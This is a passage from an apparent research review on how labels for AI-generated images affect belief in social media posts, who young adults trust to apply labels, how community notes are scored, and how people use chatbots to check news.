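Each participant saw 12 posts, mostly about politics, with blurred account names and no like counts. Six showed real photos from news outlets' accounts. The other six showed images that AI had made or altered, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. In the two groups with labels, the researchers picked three of the six AI images at random for each participant and labelled only those. Participants then rated whether the event in each image had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

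The "AI-generated" label lowered perceived authenticity by 0.091 and the "Misleading" label by 0.093. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any label as a general warning. However, both labels came with text saying that the post contained AI-made media, so the two groups received much the same information.

After participants had seen a label, they rated unlabelled images 0.019 higher (margin of error 0.006 to 0.031), which would be about two points on a 100-point scale. This rise was about a fifth of the size of the direct effect.

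Whether such a rise does any harm depends on which images benefit. The rise was 0.024 for real photos and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. The smaller rise could be due to chance, but so could the difference between the two, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit to unlabelled AI images.

Participants doubted the real photos too much, so more belief in them was an improvement. Average belief in the six real photos was only about 0.63, although every event had happened, and belief in one of Donald Trump in a safety vest was 0.53. The AI images averaged about 0.27 even without a label, so participants were already fairly good at rejecting the fakes. Seeing labels on some of the fakes may have restored a little belief in the real photos.

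Young adults may react more strongly. In the main statistical model, the rise in ratings of unlabelled images was about 0.002 larger for each year that a participant was younger than average. By that estimate, a 21-year-old's ratings would rise by about 0.04, twice the average rise. But the researchers tested several such differences at once and found no clear variation when they analysed subgroups separately. The experiment had about 78 young adults in each of its three groups, too few to show whether they react more strongly.

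Other experiments differ on the size of the effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 respondents judged political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI images made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. In *It Works When It Works* (2025), Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong found an overall effect close to zero.

Sanderson and colleagues attribute their near-zero result to two opposing effects. Seeing labelled images implied that later unlabelled ones were authentic, but it also made participants more sceptical in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This explanation is less certain than the result itself, because separating an effect into two parts requires stronger assumptions than measuring the total. It suggests why the effect might appear in some experiments and not in others. A label that reminds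 people how common fakes are could reduce belief in unlabelled posts as much as it increases it.

### How many posts a platform has to label

The German figures can illustrate how many AI-made posts a platform has to label before labelling lowers belief in them on balance. Suppose it labels a share c of them. Belief falls by 0.091 for each labelled post and rises by 0.019 for each unlabelled one, so average belief in AI-made posts changes by:

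−0.091c + 0.019(1 − c)

This is zero when c is 0.019 divided by 0.110, or about 17%. Below that share, labelling would make people believe AI-made posts slightly more on average than if the platform had no labels.

The 0.019 rise covers both real photos and AI images, but this calculation concerns only AI-made posts. Using the estimate for AI images alone, 0.011, lowers the threshold to about 11%. If belief in unlabelled AI images does not rise, any amount of labelling lowers average belief. At the top of the margin of error for the overall rise, 0.031, the threshold would be about 25%.

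Most of the platforms tested so far label a larger share of AI posts than the highest of these thresholds, but Instagram labels less than 17%. In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled only 169 of them, about a third. For a second audit in March 2026, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table applies the calculation to the share each platform labelled in the second audit.

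| Platform | AI posts labelled | Change in belief, using 0.019 | Change in belief, using 0.011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | −0.055 | −0.057 |
| YouTube | about 50% | −0.036 | −0.040 |
| TikTok | about 33% | −0.018 | −0.023 |
| Instagram | 14% | +0.003 | −0.004 |

Switching estimates changes the direction of the effect only for Instagram, where it is tiny either way. On TikTok, labels would lower belief in AI-made posts by about two points out of 100.

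The real effects could easily differ. The calculation assumes that unlabelled posts gain the same amount however many labels people see. In the experiment, labels appeared on a quarter of posts, and someone who rarely sees one on Instagram may not wonder why a post has none. People also overlook labels on a real feed, which weakens the direct effect. The audits can't show what share of all AI-made posts carries a label, because they used tools from three large companies that have promised to help platforms recognise AI content.

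Averages also don't show which posts go unlabeled. Some labels depend on metadata, information stored in the image file, which a screenshot removes. Someone who wants to pass off a fake arrest as real has more reason to take that screenshot than someone who posts an AI-made cat. If deceptive posts lose their labels more often than harmless ones, they are also more likely to gain the extra belief that comes from having no label.

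Labels can also be missing even when no one has tried to hide that an image is AI-generated. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, notes that in the March audit Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI tool as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Someone could therefore see the same picture with a label in one app and without one in another.

### A real photo with a false claim

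A post can be misleading even when it correctly has no AI label. For example, someone might illustrate an invented story with an old photograph, without using AI. Pawelczyk and colleagues couldn't study this problem because they asked only whether the event in the picture had happened.

The survey in the CISPA study had 1,354 participants, half from the US and half from the EU. Of these, 242 were aged 18 to 24, though the main analysis doesn't separate this age group from the rest. Participants judged whether the claims in 24 posts were true. One group saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI image. A third group saw labels with errors, so AI images could lack a label and human-made images could carry one.

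The labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI images. The two groups with labels judged 84.9% of these claims correctly, compared with 82.1% in the group without. But participants who saw labels also rejected more of the true claims that came with AI images, and they believed more of the false claims that came with human-made images. Their judgements of true claims with human-made images didn't clearly change.

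Taken together, the labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Participants accepted 43% of true claims and 28% of false ones without labels, and 41% and 28% with them. Discernment, the gap between the two rates, therefore fell from about 15 percentage points to 13. The drop was barely statistically significant on the researchers' own measure.

Some participants may have treated the AI label as meaning "false" and its absence as meaning "true". The researchers also suggest that labels may direct people's attention to AI and make them forget older tricks, such as taking a photo out of context. The instructions could also have contributed, because they warned the group without labels about AI images, which gave those participants a reason to doubt every picture. In the other groups, a missing label could remove that doubt.

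### When labels are wrong

In the CISPA survey, participants whose images included labelling errors believed more of the claims shown with AI images, both true and false, than participants who saw every AI image labelled. Wrong labels on human-made images had no detectable effect on belief in the claims shown with them.

Most survey participants thought that even occasional errors like these would reduce their trust in labels, and one focus group member said, "If it even happens once then no trust." Yet the group that saw wrong labels kept relying on them. Participants may not have noticed the errors, and people on a real feed would often miss them too.

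Of the 897 survey participants who gave an opinion on which labeling error was worse, 34% were more worried about AI images without a label, 17% were more worried about real images with one, and 47% thought both were equally bad. A few focus group members were surprised that a platform could wrongly label a real image at all.

Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with the vaguer "AI info" after creators complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. The correct label can also be unclear. One image in the German experiment showed the activist Greta Thunberg holding a protest sign with altered wording. Pawelczyk and colleagues counted it among the AI images but acknowledge that it could be ordinary photo editing, in which case the correct label would be "Misleading" rather than "AI-generated".

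### What suspicion does to ratings

People who suspect that AI was involved may think less of a post, whether or not they are right. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults the same article about protests in California, taken from The Conversation, a news site where academics write. The article came with either a news agency's photo, with or without the agency's credit, or a closely matched AI image, with or without a label.

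Participants later had to say from memory whether the image was AI-generated, with no option to say they weren't sure.

| Image | Share who said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photo, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photo with agency credit | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image with label | 51.6% |

Without a credit or label, people called the real photo AI about as often as they did the AI image, so many were probably guessing. Even with a label naming the AI tool, only about half said the image was AI-generated.

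Neither the AI image nor the label made a detectable difference to how many people asked for the site's newsletter. But people who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to ask for it, even if they had seen the real photo. They also rated the site as less accurate and less trustworthy.

These comparisons don't prove that suspicion lowers ratings. Someone who already distrusts a news site may be quicker to assume its pictures are fake. The researchers also asked about AI just before people rated the site, which probably strengthened the connection.

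The label on the AI image led some people to believe it was AI-generated, and Adena and colleagues used this to better isolate the effect of that belief. In this analysis, the belief lowered ratings of the site, but the result for the newsletter was too imprecise to be useful. The analysis assumes that the label affected ratings only by changing what people believed about the picture, but at least one participant took it to mean that AI had written the whole article.

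Suspecting that AI was involved seems to damage opinions of the creator more than of the content. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 people read news, travel tips, health advice or jokes, all written by humans. The researchers randomly attributed each text to a human, a human with AI assistance or AI. When participants thought AI was involved, they were less satisfied, considered the creator less qualified and assumed less effort had gone into the text, but they found it just as trustworthy and original.

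That could still matter for young adults, who often decide whether to believe a video based on who posted it. If followers wrongly suspect one of a creator's videos of being AI-generated, they may also doubt the next one.

Suspecting that content is AI-generated may reduce trust more in some settings than in others. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb host profiles written by humans. Readers trusted a profile less when they thought AI had written it, but only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Social feeds also mix human and AI content, but a host profile is a personal introduction, so the result may not apply to a news clip.

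### False accusations and convenient denials

When AI-made videos are a minority, most accusations can be wrong even if viewers detect AI better than chance. The reviewers who judged crisis videos thought 60% of the AI-made ones and 23% of the real ones were AI. If 100 of 1,000 such videos on a feed were AI-made, viewers with the same error rates would correctly suspect 60 AI-made videos and wrongly suspect 207 of the 900 real ones. More than three-quarters of their accusations would be false. A viewer who reads "this is AI" under a video therefore can't assume the comment is probably right.

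Focus group members in the CISPA study worried that false accusations would harm artists who had made their own work and make politicians seem dishonest. One group also feared that wrong labels on historical photographs could make people question events such as the Holocaust or 9/11. The study's title comes from a participant who called this "another doom".

Suspicion also gives an easy excuse to people with something to hide. A politician filmed taking a bribe can say that AI made the video, and viewers who know how realistic AI video has become can't rule it out. Legal scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend. If platforms labelled nearly all AI-made video, the missing label would weaken his claim. But he can correctly reply that platforms miss a lot of it, as the March audit found.

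None of these experiments tested such a denial on young adults, so they can't show how many would accept it. But viewers can doubt real content without a politician's prompting. The German participants doubted real news photos that nobody had disputed, and some of the young Bangladeshis in the focus groups on deepfakes had begun to doubt genuine content.

### Marking what is real

Platforms could also label real content. When Pennycook and colleagues added "Verified" labels to some headlines, people no longer believed the unlabelled ones more, presumably because a headline without either label now looked unchecked. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label in the same way. Such a label could also protect genuine footage from false claims that it is AI-generated, if forgers couldn't copy the label. C2PA, the metadata standard that several platforms use to recognise AI content,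 can also store signed information about where a real photo came from.

Viewers would still have to notice the label and believe it. The agency credit in the UK experiment was such a label, since it named the photographer, but 43% of the people who saw it said the photo was AI-generated.

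## Who stands behind the label: fact-checkers, AI tools and other users

When viewers read in a label that independent fact-checkers have flagged a video as fake, they can judge both the fact-checkers and the account that posted the video. They can apply the same quick rules to the label as to the post. Someone who thinks fact-checkers are biased may ignore the flag, just as some German students dismissed videos from "random creators".

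Many labels don't show who applied them. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, points out that people may then assume the warning comes from the platform. That assumption could weaken the warning's effect on young adults who distrust the platform. In Horne's experiment with US adults, warnings from the platform had no significant effect on people who distrusted social media platforms, or on people who distrusted news organisations.

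### Different labellers for different claims

Doctoral research at Drexel University examined how people aged 18 to 25 judge the sources of labels. It combined a survey of 1,462 adults with a diary study of 22 participants, nine of whom also joined group interviews. The most effective labeller for young adults depended on what the label said.

| What the label says | Most effective labeller for young adults |
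|---|---|
| This text is false | AI tools |
| This text is true | Professional fact-checkers |
| This image is AI-generated | AI tools |
| This image is not AI-generated | Other social media users |

The answers also varied between demographic groups of young adults, and labels influenced some groups less than others. A platform that chose the best labeller for the average young adult would therefore still fail to influence some of them. The project belongs to a small body of research on this age group that includes *Trust and Transparency* (Shusas and Forte, 2024), an exploratory study of how "emerging adults" interpret credibility indicators on social media.

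Young adults may trust different labellers for different tasks. AI tools seem well suited to detecting signs that content was AI-generated, while fact-checkers do the research needed to confirm that a report is true. Other users might have been at the scene of a photograph or recognise the street.

Young adults have good reason to trust an AI tool more when it flags an image than when it clears one. *Unspectacular Feed* tested its prototype's AI-image detector on 100 real images and 100 fully AI-generated ones. The detector flagged 73 of the AI images and only three of the real ones, so 96% of its flags were correct. Of the 124 images it cleared, 27 (22%) were AI-generated. It did much worse when AI had altered only part of a photo: in a test with 100 originals and 100 edited versions, it flagged 35 of the edited images, and 41% of the images it cleared had been edited. On a feed with fewer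 AI images, a larger share of the cleared images would be real, but mainly because most images there are real.

Other users aren't necessarily better at confirming that images are real. People who judge by eye miss many AI-made videos and wrongly suspect many real ones. A stranger's assurance that a picture is genuine is very weak evidence unless the stranger took it or knows where it came from.

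### What people say about labellers

A US survey of all age groups produced a different ranking. Jia and Lee (2024), in *Journalistic interventions matter*, asked 1,003 adults, 46 years old on average, about fact-check labels from four sources. Participants saw an example label and rated, from 1 to 7, how effective each source's labels were and how confident they were in them.

Americans in this survey gave labels from professional fact-checkers an average rating of 4.24, compared with 4.12 for news media, 4.02 for algorithms and 3.88 for other users. Fact-checkers' labels scored significantly higher than those from algorithms and other users, but not significantly higher than those from news media. The difference between algorithms and other users could be due to chance. All four averages were close to the middle of the scale, and the highest and lowest differed by only about a quarter of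 a standard deviation.

Republicans rated all four kinds of label lower than Democrats did, and people who trusted the news media rated all four higher, including those from algorithms and users. Jia and Lee also found that people who relied on algorithms to find news gave higher ratings to labels from algorithms and from other users. Many young adults mostly come across news in algorithmic feeds, so a younger sample might have rated fact-checkers' labels above the others by a smaller margin.

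### What people do when they see a warning

People may praise fact-checkers in a survey but pay more attention to an AI warning when they see one. In May 2023, Horne ran an experiment with 2,049 Facebook or Twitter users, a sample that skewed young, liberal and college-educated. Each person judged eight posts, four of them false. In four of the five groups, every false post carried a warning from fact-checkers, an AI tool, other users or the platform, depending on the group.

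Warnings from AI, fact-checkers, other users and the platform all reduced trust in the false posts. The AI warning reduced it most, but its difference from the user and platform warnings was no longer significant after Horne corrected for the number of comparisons, and its difference from the fact-checker warning was never significant. Only the warning from other users didn't clearly reduce people's willingness to share the posts.

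The source of the warning mattered much more to people who distrusted news organisations. Among them, the AI warning lowered trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for fact-checkers and 0.20 for other users. People who trusted news organisations responded about equally to all the warnings. They may see fact-checkers as part of the same profession as journalists, whereas people who distrust news organisations may see AI as impartial. The sample leaned towards distrust of the news media, which probably helped make the AI warning the most effective overall.

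A UK trial also found that AI warnings did at least as well as warnings from fact-checkers. In Ofcom's *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026), 6,000 adults judged ten true posts and five false ones in March 2025 and said how confident they were. Their answers gave an accuracy score from 0 to 100, which averaged 65.6 without labels, 68.7 with an AI label on the false posts, 68.0 with a fact-checker label and 66.5 with crowdsourced notes. The difference between the AI and fact-checker labels could easily be due to chance, and the notes did not significantly improve on having no label.

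The AI and fact-checker labels said that their source had flagged the information "as fake", while the notes said that community members had flagged that it "might be fake", and then gave an explanation. Ofcom acknowledges that the notes' more tentative wording may explain part of the result, as may a belief that institutions and software are more impartial than other users.

The labels raised scores only slightly, even though they were always right and participants earned a bonus for each correct answer. Anyone who followed them with full confidence would have scored 100, so evidently many participants overlooked the labels or preferred their own judgement. A short quiz beforehand on how to spot false content raised the score to 70.0, although it flagged no posts.

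*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) found in an experiment with 1,000 participants that AI-generated credibility scores had more effect than likes and shares on how people judged political news. This influence helps readers only if the scores are accurate. Horne and Ofcom tested only accurate warnings, so their results can't show whether people would follow a mistaken AI warning just as readily.

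### The same label with a different signature

Labels from different sources usually also differ in wording, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the source. Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*. In April 2025, they showed each of 1,018 Dutch adults (average age 49) one of ten false posts with an AI-generated image. One post showed the Frisian Islands under water, and another showed refugees putting up tents in a public park.

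A quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw a tag reading "Made with AI", one attributing the flag to independent fact-checkers, or one reading "Readers added context". A message below the tag said that the source had determined that AI created the photo, and that the claim in the post was misleading. Only the name of the source varied. These labels therefore combined a process label with a harm label.

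On a scale from 1 to 7, belief in the false claim averaged 3.07 without a label, 2.84 with the AI label, 2.76 with the fact-check label and 2.69 with the readers' note. The image's average credibility fell from 3.72 without a label to between 3.33 and 3.50 with one. Neither set of differences was statistically significant. Weikmann and colleagues conclude that labels were largely ineffective, but every label moved the averages in the expected direction, and with about 250 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

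The labels' effect depended on the topic. For the posts about immigration, the readers' note clearly lowered belief in the false claim, from 3.31 to 2.56. The note lowered the image's credibility most among people hostile to immigration and those with little trust in fact-checkers. For the posts about climate change, no label did significantly better than having none in the main analysis.

Perhaps people who resist correction by an institution accept it more easily from fellow readers. However, the tag "Readers added context" was less memorable than the others. Exposure to it accounted for only 5% of the variation in whether participants later named readers as the source, compared with 24% for the fact-checkers' tag. If many people didn't remember that readers had written the note, trust in readers can't fully explain why it worked. The immigration result also needs to be replicated, because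 it comes from about 130 people per group and is one of many comparisons.

### Why the rankings disagree

The table compares the three labellers that all four studies tested. The measures differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study and measure | Fact-checkers | AI or algorithms | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Lee: rated effectiveness, 1 to 7 | 4.24 | 4.02 | 3.88 |
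| Horne: fall in trust in false posts, scale from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Ofcom: rise in accuracy score, 0 to 100 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Weikmann and colleagues: fall in belief in false claims, 1 to 7 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

Each labeller ranks first in at least one row, and most of the differences within a row are small enough that they could be due to chance. There is therefore no settled finding about everyone else for the Drexel results on young adults to contradict.

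The two studies seem to conflict partly because their labels said different things. Jia and Lee asked about labels on false or misleading posts, so their results don't show who should confirm that a text is true or that a photo is real. For true text, the young adults also favoured fact-checkers. The studies disagree only about labels on false text, where AI tools did best with young adults but respondents in the all-age survey put fact-checkers ahead of algorithms.

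The timing of the studies could explain much of that disagreement. Jia and Lee ran their survey in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, when "algorithm" probably made most people think of the software that ranks a feed. By the time of Horne's experiment, many participants had heard of or used a program that could discuss a news story. The wording matters too, since someone who resents "the algorithm" for what it shows them may still be impressed by "AI".

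The results probably also depend on the kind of question asked. Jia and Lee asked people to compare labellers in general, which encourages them to name the one with the best reputation. Horne and Ofcom measured how labels changed people's judgements of particular posts, and found that AI did at least as well as fact-checkers. However, Horne cites earlier research in which fact-checkers' warnings deterred sharing more than AI warnings did, so AI doesn't always do as well when researchers measure reactions.

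Age is probably a weak explanation for the success of AI labels, which did well both with Horne's participants, who skewed young, and with Ofcom's, who represented the UK adult population. Horne's results suggest that young adults' slightly lower trust in news would give AI a small advantage, but the difference between age groups is probably too small to change how the labels rank by itself. A proper test would show the same labels to younger and older people at the same time.

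*When AI fact-checks false short-form health videos* (2025) extends the comparison to short video, examining whether people judge a false health video differently when the fact-checker is AI rather than a human, such as a platform administrator. Health videos are an important case because the German students were especially confident they could judge them without help. A viewer who is already sure about a diet tip has little reason to care whether AI or a human disputes it.

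### How a community note reaches a post

On some platforms, other users now do much of the work that fact-checkers used to do. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the US. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, Facebook, Instagram and Threads use notes from users, rather than outside fact-checkers, to decide which posts need context. Meta says it doesn't decide what users write or how they rate the notes.

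The system comes from X. Users who have signed up as contributors can propose a note on any post. Before a note can become public, X shows it to other contributors through alerts and a special tab, prioritizing notes on posts it expects many people to see. It tries to collect ratings from people with different points of view. Raters say whether the note is helpful. On Meta's apps, they can also give reasons, such as whether the note is relevant to the post, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes*.

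A simple majority isn't enough to publish a note. Software first estimates how each rater would be expected to rate each note, using a model that can be written as:

expected rating = μ + r + n + (v × w)

Here μ is the average rating across all notes, r is how generous the rater usually is, and n is how helpful the note is. The last term is the product of v, the rater's position on a spectrum of viewpoints, and w, the note's position on it. If the two are on the same side, the product is positive and the expected rating goes up. *Community Notes by X* explains that the software infers this spectrum from patterns in who agrees with whom. It also attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint, so n reflects only the approval that viewpoint doesn't explain. If n is above a set threshold, the note appears under the post for everyone.

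Suppose 80 people on the left and 20 on the right rate two notes. Everyone on the left finds the first note helpful and nobody on the right does, so its approval is 80%. The second note is rated helpful by 56 people on the left and 14 on the right, which is 70% of each side. The first note is more popular, but a rater in the political middle would have about a 50% chance of finding it helpful, compared with 70% for the second. The second note therefore gets the higher score and is more likely to appear.

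This makes notes harder to manipulate than comments, but people can still manipulate them. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note that refuted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs. The note reached "helpful" status about three hours after it was proposed. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost that status. The magazine's researchers found at least 20 other such appeals by that channel and another one.

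Even without sabotage, people who saw the post in its first three hours saw no note. Many viewers of a fast-spreading AI video will also see it before a note appears. Contributors on Meta's apps also can't edit a note after submitting it. If a contributor writes that a picture is AI-made and the photographer then produces the original, the contributor can only delete the note.

### Young adults and notes from other users

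The evidence on young adults' trust in community notes is indirect. In the Drexel research, labels from other users worked best for saying that an image isn't AI-made, but labels from AI tools or fact-checkers were more effective for the other three kinds of label. In Anter and Kümpel's TikTok diary study, the German students mostly relied on their own knowledge and intuition. When they occasionally looked beyond a video, they mainly checked the comments. Young adults who already use comments to settle their doubts might also be comfortable relying on community notes.

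Young adults might also trust a note from other users for the wrong reason. The best reason to take a note seriously is that people who usually disagree with each other found it helpful, but the "Readers added context" tag doesn't mention this. A young woman who sees the tag under a video may wrongly picture one person with an opinion, or a large crowd that voted. Weikmann and colleagues found that people with more faith in the judgement of crowds were no more responsive to the note than others, which suggests that the tag didn't make them think of a crowd.

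### Crediting the work instead of labelling the post

All these labels give viewers someone else's verdict. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), by two researchers at the MIT Media Lab, proposes giving them a record of how the creator made the image. Creators state which AI techniques they used and why. They can also attach the original picture and their prompts, and mark the altered areas. Viewers can open this record, see whether a detector's result matches it, and hide the AI-made parts of an image. Each profile also shows how many of the creator's posts involve AI and how many of those the creator disclosed.

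The researchers tested the prototype with 15 creators and 15 viewers, all US adults, using posts about the conflict between Iran and the US. Viewers liked the records but still doubted the images. For an AI-made image of a world leader, they rated their comfort with the disclosure at an average of 3.5 out of 5, but rated the image's authenticity at only 1.7. One viewer said they trusted AI images less "even if it's proactively disclosed by the publisher", which is sensible because honestly disclosing how a fake image was made doesn't make it authentic.

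The records could affect opinions of the creator more than of the image. Fourteen of the 15 viewers said information on a creator's profile influenced how much they trusted the post. Young adults tend to judge a video by who posted it, so a history of these records would suit them. It also takes time to build, which makes it hard to fake. Creators seem to take a similar view, as 11 of the 15 thought the effort of disclosing added credibility, though seven found it time-consuming.

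But creators do not reliably describe their own work, even when they have no reason to lie, so viewers may find errors even in a detailed record of how AI was used. Each creator in the study uploaded the same three images and described how AI had been used. For a fully AI-generated picture of an airstrike, nine chose "scene simulation", two chose visual enhancement and one chose audio cleanup, although the picture had no sound. Only six marked nearly the whole image as AI-made. For another image, nine creators attached a source picture, although the task had supplied no original.

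Of the 15 viewers, 12 believed that the detector could identify AI content accurately. One wrote that they didn't know how it worked but that it "does appear very confident though". However, the researchers had chosen only AI images that the detector recognised, so the viewers never saw it miss one. In the separate test it missed 65 of the 100 edited photos, so the viewers' confidence may not last in ordinary use. Another viewer asked, "What if AI is wrong?", raising the opposite danger that the detector might flag something real.

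## Checking with search engines and chatbots, and judging what chatbots say

Labels and notes come attached to a post, so viewers see them without effort. To find out more, they have to stop scrolling and look elsewhere. They might use a search engine, a news website or, increasingly, a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

### What makes people leave the feed

Doubt alone seldom leads people to check what they see, and the German students in the TikTok diary study left many doubtful videos unchecked. People also need a reason to want more confidence, such as interest in the topic. For example, someone who doesn't follow football has no reason to check a half-believed report about a player's transfer.

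Robertson and colleagues report that 35% of young adults were very or extremely interested in news in 2025, compared with 52% of people aged 55 and over. Young adults were also more likely to say they avoid news because they find it hard to understand. Some may therefore leave the feed to find out what a report means rather than whether it's true. A chatbot can help with both. If someone asks it to explain a new rent law and it finds no such law, they have checked the report without meaning to.

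High stakes should also lead people to check more, but people can misjudge the stakes. The German students were more cautious about political videos than about health tips, although bad health advice could harm them more directly.

Asking a chatbot takes less time and effort than a traditional search, because people can upload a screenshot, ask in their own words and read one answer instead of comparing several pages. If a check takes 20 seconds instead of five minutes, people may check posts they otherwise wouldn't.

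### What people say and what they do

Checking sounds common when surveys ask about it in general terms. *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, used an Opinium survey of 1,000 university students in Great Britain, conducted in April 2026. According to Educate Magazine's *Only one in five say education prepares young people for AI future*, 43% of students said they usually or always check what AI produces before using it.

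People seem to check less often when researchers give them something specific to judge. In the deepfake test with 21-to-35-year-olds, participants consulted several sources for only 21% of their deepfake judgements, even though their only task was to decide what was real.

The two kinds of figure are not directly comparable, because the 43% is a share of people and the 21% is a share of judgements. Someone who doubts ten posts a day and looks up one a week checks one doubtful post in 70, but might still say they check posts.

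The students were also describing how they check AI output, which they often use for their studies. They can lose marks for a made-up source in an essay, but they usually wouldn't notice any consequences from being wrong about a news story. So they probably check a chatbot's answers about the news less often than the 43% suggests.

### How many young adults ask chatbots about news

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 17% of its youngest age group use chatbots for news every week, compared with 5% of the oldest group and 10% of all respondents. The figure for young adults was about 15% in 2025. Use grew fastest among people aged 25 to 34. Only 1% of all respondents call AI their main source of news.

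The table shows how people use chatbots for news. The institute doesn't break these uses down by age, so the last column estimates them for young adults by assuming that the 17% who get news from chatbots use them in the same ways as people of other ages.

| Use | Share of chatbot news users, all ages | Rough estimate for all young adults |
|---|---|---|
| Asking follow-up questions | 42% | 7% |
| Getting the latest news | 35% | 6% |
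| Summarising news | 34% | 6% |
| Judging whether a source is reliable | 33% | 6% |
| Making news easier to understand | 30% | 5% |

The last estimate is probably too low, since Robertson and colleagues found that young adults are more likely than older people to use AI to simplify complex stories. Using AI to judge sources is relatively common in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low, and in Turkey and Hong Kong, where the press is less free. People in the UK and Canada most often ask it for summaries.

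These figures leave out many of the checks that a feed might prompt. Someone who sees a TikTok video about magnesium and asks a chatbot whether it helps with sleep probably doesn't think of that as using AI for news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters Institute survey in nine countries, reports that 38% of respondents of all ages had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. In the six countries with earlier data, 18% had used it to answer factual questions and only 9% for news.

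Someone who chooses a search engine instead may still get an answer from AI. Simon reports that 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated answers in search results in the past week. According to the Reuters Institute, Google turns these answers off for some searches about breaking news and shows links to news stories. Someone checking a report of an explosion an hour ago may therefore see journalists' work rather than the AI summary that may appear first when they look up the background to a war.

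### When the chatbot is the source

A person who asks a chatbot whether a video is real is using it to check a source. If they then ask what happened, they are using the chatbot itself as a source. They may not notice the change, since both answers appear in the same conversation and in the same style.

A chatbot's answer lacks most of the cues on a social media feed. It usually has no named author, verification tick, like count or comments from other readers. An AI label wouldn't help anyone choose between answers, because AI wrote them all. The classic division of credibility into source, message and medium is also hard to apply, since "ChatGPT" names both the source and the medium. People have to judge the answer by their opinion of the chatbot, the text itself and any links it includes.

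In an interview study of 25 US college students, conducted during an earlier generation of ChatGPT, participants mentioned using other cues in place of the missing ones, including whether the answers were consistent with each other, their tone, and which version of ChatGPT had produced them.

Getting the same answer from a chatbot twice is weaker evidence that the answer is correct than agreement between two news outlets. Two newsrooms that confirm a story separately are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, but a chatbot that took a wrong date from a website may well find the same website when someone asks again. Inconsistent answers are more informative, because if a chatbot gives two different dates for one event, at least one must be wrong.

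Tone is an even weaker cue, because a chatbot can write a wrong answer as calmly and fluently as a right one. The chatbot's version is a better cue if newer versions make fewer mistakes. Like a broadcaster's reputation, it helps people guess how often answers are right, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. The cue also goes out of date, so a student who stopped trusting ChatGPT after a bad experience with an old version may now be too sceptical of newer ones.

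### How often people open the sources

Many chatbot answers have no named author, and links are the closest substitute. A user who opens a link can judge the outlet behind a claim and check whether the page supports the claim. The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they click through to the original news source, and why.

| Where people get news | All respondents who always or often click through | People who click because they want more detail |
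|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 4% | 51% |
| Search engines | 19% | 59% |
| Social media | 17% | 60% |

The 4% is a share of all respondents, only 9% of whom use chatbots for news. Dividing 4% by 9%, and allowing for rounding, suggests that between 37% and 53% of chatbot news users say they always or often click through to a link. People may exaggerate, as the institute warns, because they remember badly or want to sound careful.

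People who click through from a chatbot are less likely than those who click through from search engines or social media to want more detail, and more likely to want to verify the news or learn about the source. They may be more doubtful of what they read in a chatbot, or the chatbot may already have given them all the detail they wanted.

People who use chatbots for news also tend to be more interested in news than other people. Among respondents who are extremely interested in news, 19% use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. A young adult who asks a chatbot about a single odd post may therefore be less likely to open the links than these users are.

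### The survey in England

A much larger share of young people seem to trust AI to check information than use it to judge news sources. In August 2026, the think tank Public First surveyed more than 4,000 people aged 11 to 24 in England and found that 47% trusted AI more than humans when checking information (Yıldırım, 2026, *İngiltere'de gençlerin yarısı, yapay zekaya daha fazla güveniyor*). Black Country Radio's *Nearly half of young people trust AI over a human for fact-checking* (2026), a story from Sky News, reports that this preference for AI was stronger among young men.

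The story gives neither the question's wording nor a separate figure for young adults, and both could matter a great deal. For example, if 18-to-24-year-olds made up half of the sample, the share of them who preferred AI would be 39% or 55%, depending on whether the share among under-18s was 55% or 39%.

The comparison with "a human" is also vague, because respondents may have pictured a classmate, a doctor or a professional fact-checker. It makes sense to trust a chatbot over a classmate about the date of a battle, but much less so to trust it over a witness about what happened outside the school that morning. The Drexel research on labels suggests that young adults draw such distinctions, since the best labeller for them depended on what the label said.

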